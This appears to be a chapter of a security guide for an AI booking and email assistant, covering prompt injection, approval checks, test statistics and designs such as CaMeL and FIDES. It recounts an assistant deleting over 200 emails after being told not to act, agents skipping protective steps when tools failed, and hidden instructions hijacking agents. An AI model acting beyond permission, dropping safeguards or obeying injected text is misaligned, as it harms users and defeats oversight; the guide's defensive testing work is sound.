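In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw access to her real inbox. OpenClaw is also the assistant in *MATRA*'s booking-platform case. Yue described what happened in posts on X, quoted in TechBriefly (2026). She asked the assistant to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the assistant then apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise was more text from the same model, so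 it didn't enforce the approval requirement any more than Yue's instruction had.

Nobody had attacked the assistant, and it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. But Yue's real inbox was larger. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure came during "compaction", when the application shortens text that has grown too long for the model. If the shortened version left out Yue's instruction, the model chose its next actions without it. The test inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction, so the weeks of good results may not have tested it at all.

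Yan cites the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language may not be an enforced boundary, and that a person may intervene too late. If the application had held every deletion for approval, the emails would have stayed in the inbox no matter what the model had lost from its text. The incident also suggests a requirement that the booking firm's list lacks: *when the owner presses "stop" on any device, the application shall run no further tool calls.* A tester can start a long task, press the button and count the calls that follow. Sending a stop message only to the model would not meet this requirement.

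### The three requirements in full

An agent can also drop a protection when a tool fails. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested seven models on tasks that required a protective step before a risky one, such as scanning a file before uploading it. When the researchers made the protective tool fail, the agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally. With random faults, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed its task, so someone who checked only the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

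In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues had a program check the protection immediately before each risky action. Agents lost no protections in 576 runs with this check, compared with 97 losses in 288 runs without it. The program also rejected all 112 test operations that relied on permission that was no longer valid. A requirement should therefore specify what happens if the check itself fails, and an approval should cover only one exact action.

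The table shows R1 to R3 rewritten on this basis. Its last row names the person who keeps the test up to date and decides on exceptions.

| | R1: new recipients | R2: customers' data | R3: calendar deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A task has loaded an outsider's text, and the model calls a tool that would send an email or invitation to an address in neither the relevant booking record nor the owner's request. | A task has loaded a customer's message or can send anything to a customer. | The model calls any tool that can remove an event, including one that moves events by deleting and recreating them. |
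| Constraint | The application shall hold the message until the owner approves its exact address and text. If the approval step fails, the message shall not go out. | The application shall give the model only that customer's messages, the bookings that customer may see, and free times without names. | The application shall keep the event until the owner approves its deletion. An interrupted move shall leave the booking on either the old date or the new one. |
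| Enforcing component | A check in front of the mail and calendar tools | The mail search, records and calendar tools | A check in front of the calendar tool |
| Test | A script tries unlisted addresses as main recipient, copied recipient and event guest, then repeats this with the approval step switched off. Nothing may leave without approval. | Each invented customer's record contains a unique code word. During a task for Maria, a script requests every record. Only Maria's code word may appear in the results. | A script tries to delete every event and interrupts several moves halfway. Every booking must still be in the calendar. |
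| Person responsible | The developer of the mail tool | The developer of the records tool; the firm's owner decides who may see a shared booking | The developer of the calendar tool |

The new wording lets ordinary code apply the requirements. R1 now applies whenever a task has loaded any text from an outsider. Code can't judge whether "deal with my inbox" includes deleting an appointment, so R3 now requires approval for each deletion, even one the owner has clearly requested. R2 now limits what the model receives. The separate task that answers the owner's questions about several customers shall load no mail and have no means of sending anything.

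In all three tests, a script replaces the model and makes the most harmful tool calls it can. If a requirement still holds, it does not depend on how the model behaves, and a single failure shows that the code is wrong. Repeating one case 300 times would add little, because the code will normally give the same result each time. The tester should look for different cases, such as a forged sender or a calendar tool that emails every guest when an event changes.

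The main uncertainty is whether the checks cover every tool. Yan built a program in which a language model labels tools by their effects, so that one rule about deletion can apply to all tools that delete. The model's action labels exactly matched those of human annotators in 69% of cases in a test on 100 previously unseen tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The booking firm has only a few tools and can label them by hand.

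R1 and R3 also depend on the owner, because code can guarantee that the application asks for approval but not that the owner reads the request. R2 doesn't have this weakness because it requires no approval while a task is running.

### What a clean test shows

Testing the model's behaviour takes many trials. Suppose a tester sends the assistant 300 hostile messages and none of them works. If each message had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of this result would be

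0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A higher success rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the tester can report with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. The upper bound after *n* trials without a success is roughly 3/*n*. If one of the 300 messages had worked, the bound would be about 1.6%.

A rate of 1% is not low enough for email. If 100 hostile messages arrive, the probability that at least one works is

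1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Reducing this to 5% would require a success rate of about 0.05% per message, and the tester would need about 5,800 trials without a success to demonstrate that rate.

Both calculations assume that every message has the same independent chance of success, but this assumption fails when attackers adapt. The tester's 300 messages represent only the kinds of message that the tester thought of. An attacker can study the defence and write another kind, which the 1% bound doesn't apply to. The attacker's own attempts aren't independent either, because each failure on a private copy of the assistant can show what to change. The hundredth attempt may therefore be much more likely to work than the first. But if the attacker sends 100 copies of a message that never works, all of them will fail.

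Tests should include attackers who revise their messages. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes programs that refine hostile emails according to the model's responses. Google then tests the refined emails on many conversation histories, because a real attacker doesn't know what else the conversation contains. It wants these attacks to be as strong as possible, since weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

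The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to take control of an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that every model was vulnerable. Testers should therefore check the log for harmful tool calls, because the assistant's reply to the owner can look normal.

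### Published success rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives detailed figures from tests the company ran before releasing the model. The table shows results for models that reason before they act. The extra safeguards include probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, the safeguards also include a second program that can block dangerous tool calls.

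| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Success without extra safeguards | Success with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fable 5.1 | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Opus 5 | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
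| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Web browsing | Fable 5.1 | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The Gray Swan benchmark uses attacks from its competitions and reports the probability that an attacker succeeds within the allowed number of attempts. Its tool-use scenarios are closest to the booking assistant's work, and in those, attackers had a 0.0% success rate against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. Most of the successful attacks were on agents that operate a computer through its screen.

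The same model can score differently when the test changes. The Decoder earlier reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on this benchmark. The September figure is 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and let older models answer some of the requests. A firm that copied either number into a requirement would also need to record the test version.

The coding results show that a low attack success rate may depend on the attacker as much as on the model. Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer models in the same scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. A second version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target and repeated attempts may reveal them.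 The tasks also involved writing code, so the figure isn't an estimate for a mail assistant.

The earlier attacker's results are also far from what the independence assumption predicts. If every attempt on Opus 5 had had the same 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have succeeded at least once in nearly all 40. They did so in only 27, so some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. The booking firm should report results separately for each kind of task, because an average could hide one on which the assistant nearly always fails.

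Fable 5.1's coding results partly reflect another model, because safety classifiers sent about 64% of the requests in the stronger test to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 alone would have resisted the attacks, because the requests it answered weren't a random sample. The firm needs to test the assistant with the same settings and fallback models it will use in practice.

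The absence of successful attacks in the browsing test is limited evidence of security. The ten attempts at each scenario are probably not independent. Counting each scenario as one trial gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the success rate, compared with about 0.27% if all 1,100 attempts were independent. The attacks were also developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and were not revised to get past the safeguards in the test.

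Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Gray Swan has launched a public comparison of models from different developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. The choice of model therefore matters, but no model on the list stopped every attack.

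Developers don't all publish comparable figures. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connected services, while Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models contained no injection results. Only Anthropic showed how the success rate of attacks rose with repeated attempts.

In their review *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found that defences have had limited testing against adaptive attackers and that measurements are hard to compare. The October 2025 study that Willison summarised is an exception, and its adaptive attacks broke most of the defences tested. A firm choosing a filter should therefore ask its supplier whether the testers could revise their attacks after seeing how the filter responded.

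### Turning behaviour into something code can enforce

Some designs avoid relying on a low success rate by preventing untrusted text from choosing the assistant's actions. One of them is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program before anyone opens the mail. For the booking firm, the program could look like this:

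```
for message in booking_requests(this_week):
    booking = find_booking(sender(message))
    date = read_date(message)        # second model, no tools
    if is_free(date):
        move(booking, date)
        send_confirmation(booking.address, date)
```

A second model reads each customer's message, but it has no tools and can return only a date. Ordinary code runs the program, recording where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the code checks those records against the firm's rules.

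Suppose a message contains hidden instructions to forward the week's bookings. The second model may be misled, but the program has no step that forwards anything, and the confirmation's address comes from the booking record. As with the *Twin Agent* design, the message can at most supply a strange date. Instead of requiring that the model shall never follow a stranger's instructions, which can't be verified, the firm can require that *text from outsiders shall not add a tool call or supply a recipient's address*. A tester can check this by having the second model return the worst values its format allows.

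FIDES, a Microsoft design from the same year, still lets the planning model choose actions one at a time. The application labels each piece of data with how much it trusts the source and who may see the content. Anything derived from that data inherits its labels. Once an untrusted email has influenced the planner, fixed rules can block consequential tool calls. To keep the planner usable, the application can store the email in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. A separate model can inspect the email and return an answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no.

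These designs check some of what Siu and colleagues' security properties require, such as whether information may go to a particular recipient, without having to infer the model's reasoning. They still depend on correct rules. If the firm's rules let any customer receive any booking, the code will allow one customer's booking to be sent to another.

CaMeL's security guarantees also make it somewhat less useful. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking systems. AgentDojo hides attacks in the data an agent retrieves and measures how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

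The booking assistant could lose more, because many of its tasks are unclear until it reads the mail. If the owner says "deal with my inbox", a planner that can't see the messages has no basis for choosing between moving a booking, answering a question about parking and handling a complaint. FIDES has a similar problem when a task needs the planner to read the hidden text. The firm can reduce the loss by writing fixed programs for making, moving and cancelling bookings. The second model would then choose one of the three or "other", and the owner would deal with everything under "other". The firm would still have to check that a hostile message can't do harm by making the model choose the wrong program.

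### What separation cannot prevent

A false summary can get past both designs, because the owner wants the assistant to report what the mail contains. If a hidden passage makes the second model describe a fake invoice as urgent and approved, the program can deliver that summary as planned. The owner may then pay the attacker, even though the assistant made no unauthorised tool call.

Code can still help here. The application can label every statement that comes from a customer's message, show the sender's address, and display the original passage next to any mention of a payment. Whether the model describes the invoice correctly remains a matter of behaviour, so this requirement needs a rate:

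- Condition: a message contains a false payment request, and the owner asks for a summary.
- Constraint: the summary shall present the request as genuine no more than 1% of the time, as an upper bound with 95% confidence.
- Enforcing component: none for the model's wording. The application adds the sender's address and the original passage.
- Test: the assistant summarises 300 different messages from a fixed collection without a failure. In a separate test, an attacker may revise each of ten messages 200 times, and the tester reports how many eventually work.
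- Person responsible: the firm's owner.

The tester should keep the two results separate. The fixed collection is useful for comparing versions of the assistant, and the revised messages show how long the assistant resists a persistent attacker. If most of the revised messages eventually work, the firm should assume that a determined attacker can falsify a summary, and it has to rely on its rule that the owner calls the supplier on a known number before changing payment details.

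Other harms remain. A customer can still ask for a date just to block it, and a supplier can lie in a message that contains no instructions. Even if the system works as its developers intended, an owner can approve a bad email and send it.

### When to reopen the requirements

A passed test shows only how the assistant behaved when it was tested. The firm should record the model, settings, tools and set of tests used for each result, and review the requirements when any of them changes.

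| Change | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| A new model, including a cheaper or fallback model | Repeat the behavioural tests and compare the rates with the old ones. Run the scripts again if the application has changed too. |
| A new tool, or a new function in an old one | List everything it can send, change or delete, and put it behind the checks for R1 and R3 before the model can use it. |
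| A new data source, or a much larger one | Find out who can write to it, repeat the code-word test for R2, and run tasks long enough to trigger compaction. |
| An incident at the firm or in a similar product | Reconstruct the route, check whether the firm's assistant has it, and add the case to the permanent tests. |

The firm's contract should require the supplier to announce any change of model in advance, because a new model can be less resistant to some attacks even if it performs well overall. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the inexpensive Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. A supplier that switched to Haiku to save money could therefore change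 the booking assistant's risk without changing any of its features.

New tools can undo protections that already work. If the firm adds text messaging, an attacker could use it to send out the bookings that R1 keeps out of email. *MATRA*'s case showed that some controls work only as a set, so the team should retest the whole set, not just the new tool. A data source can also change while its name stays the same. Yue's assistant moved from one inbox to a larger one that contained important emails.

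After an incident, the team should first find out whether the requirement was missing, the code failed to enforce it, or a person approved the action. If the assistant deletes an appointment because a new calendar function bypassed R3's check, the developer has to extend the check to cover that function. If the owner approved the deletion without reading the request, stricter code won't help, and the firm should look for a way to ask for approval less often.

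The firm also needs to repeat the behavioural tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, because attackers can improve while the assistant stays the same. Each time, the team should replace some of the old messages with newly published attacks and keep the rest so that it can compare the results with earlier rounds.
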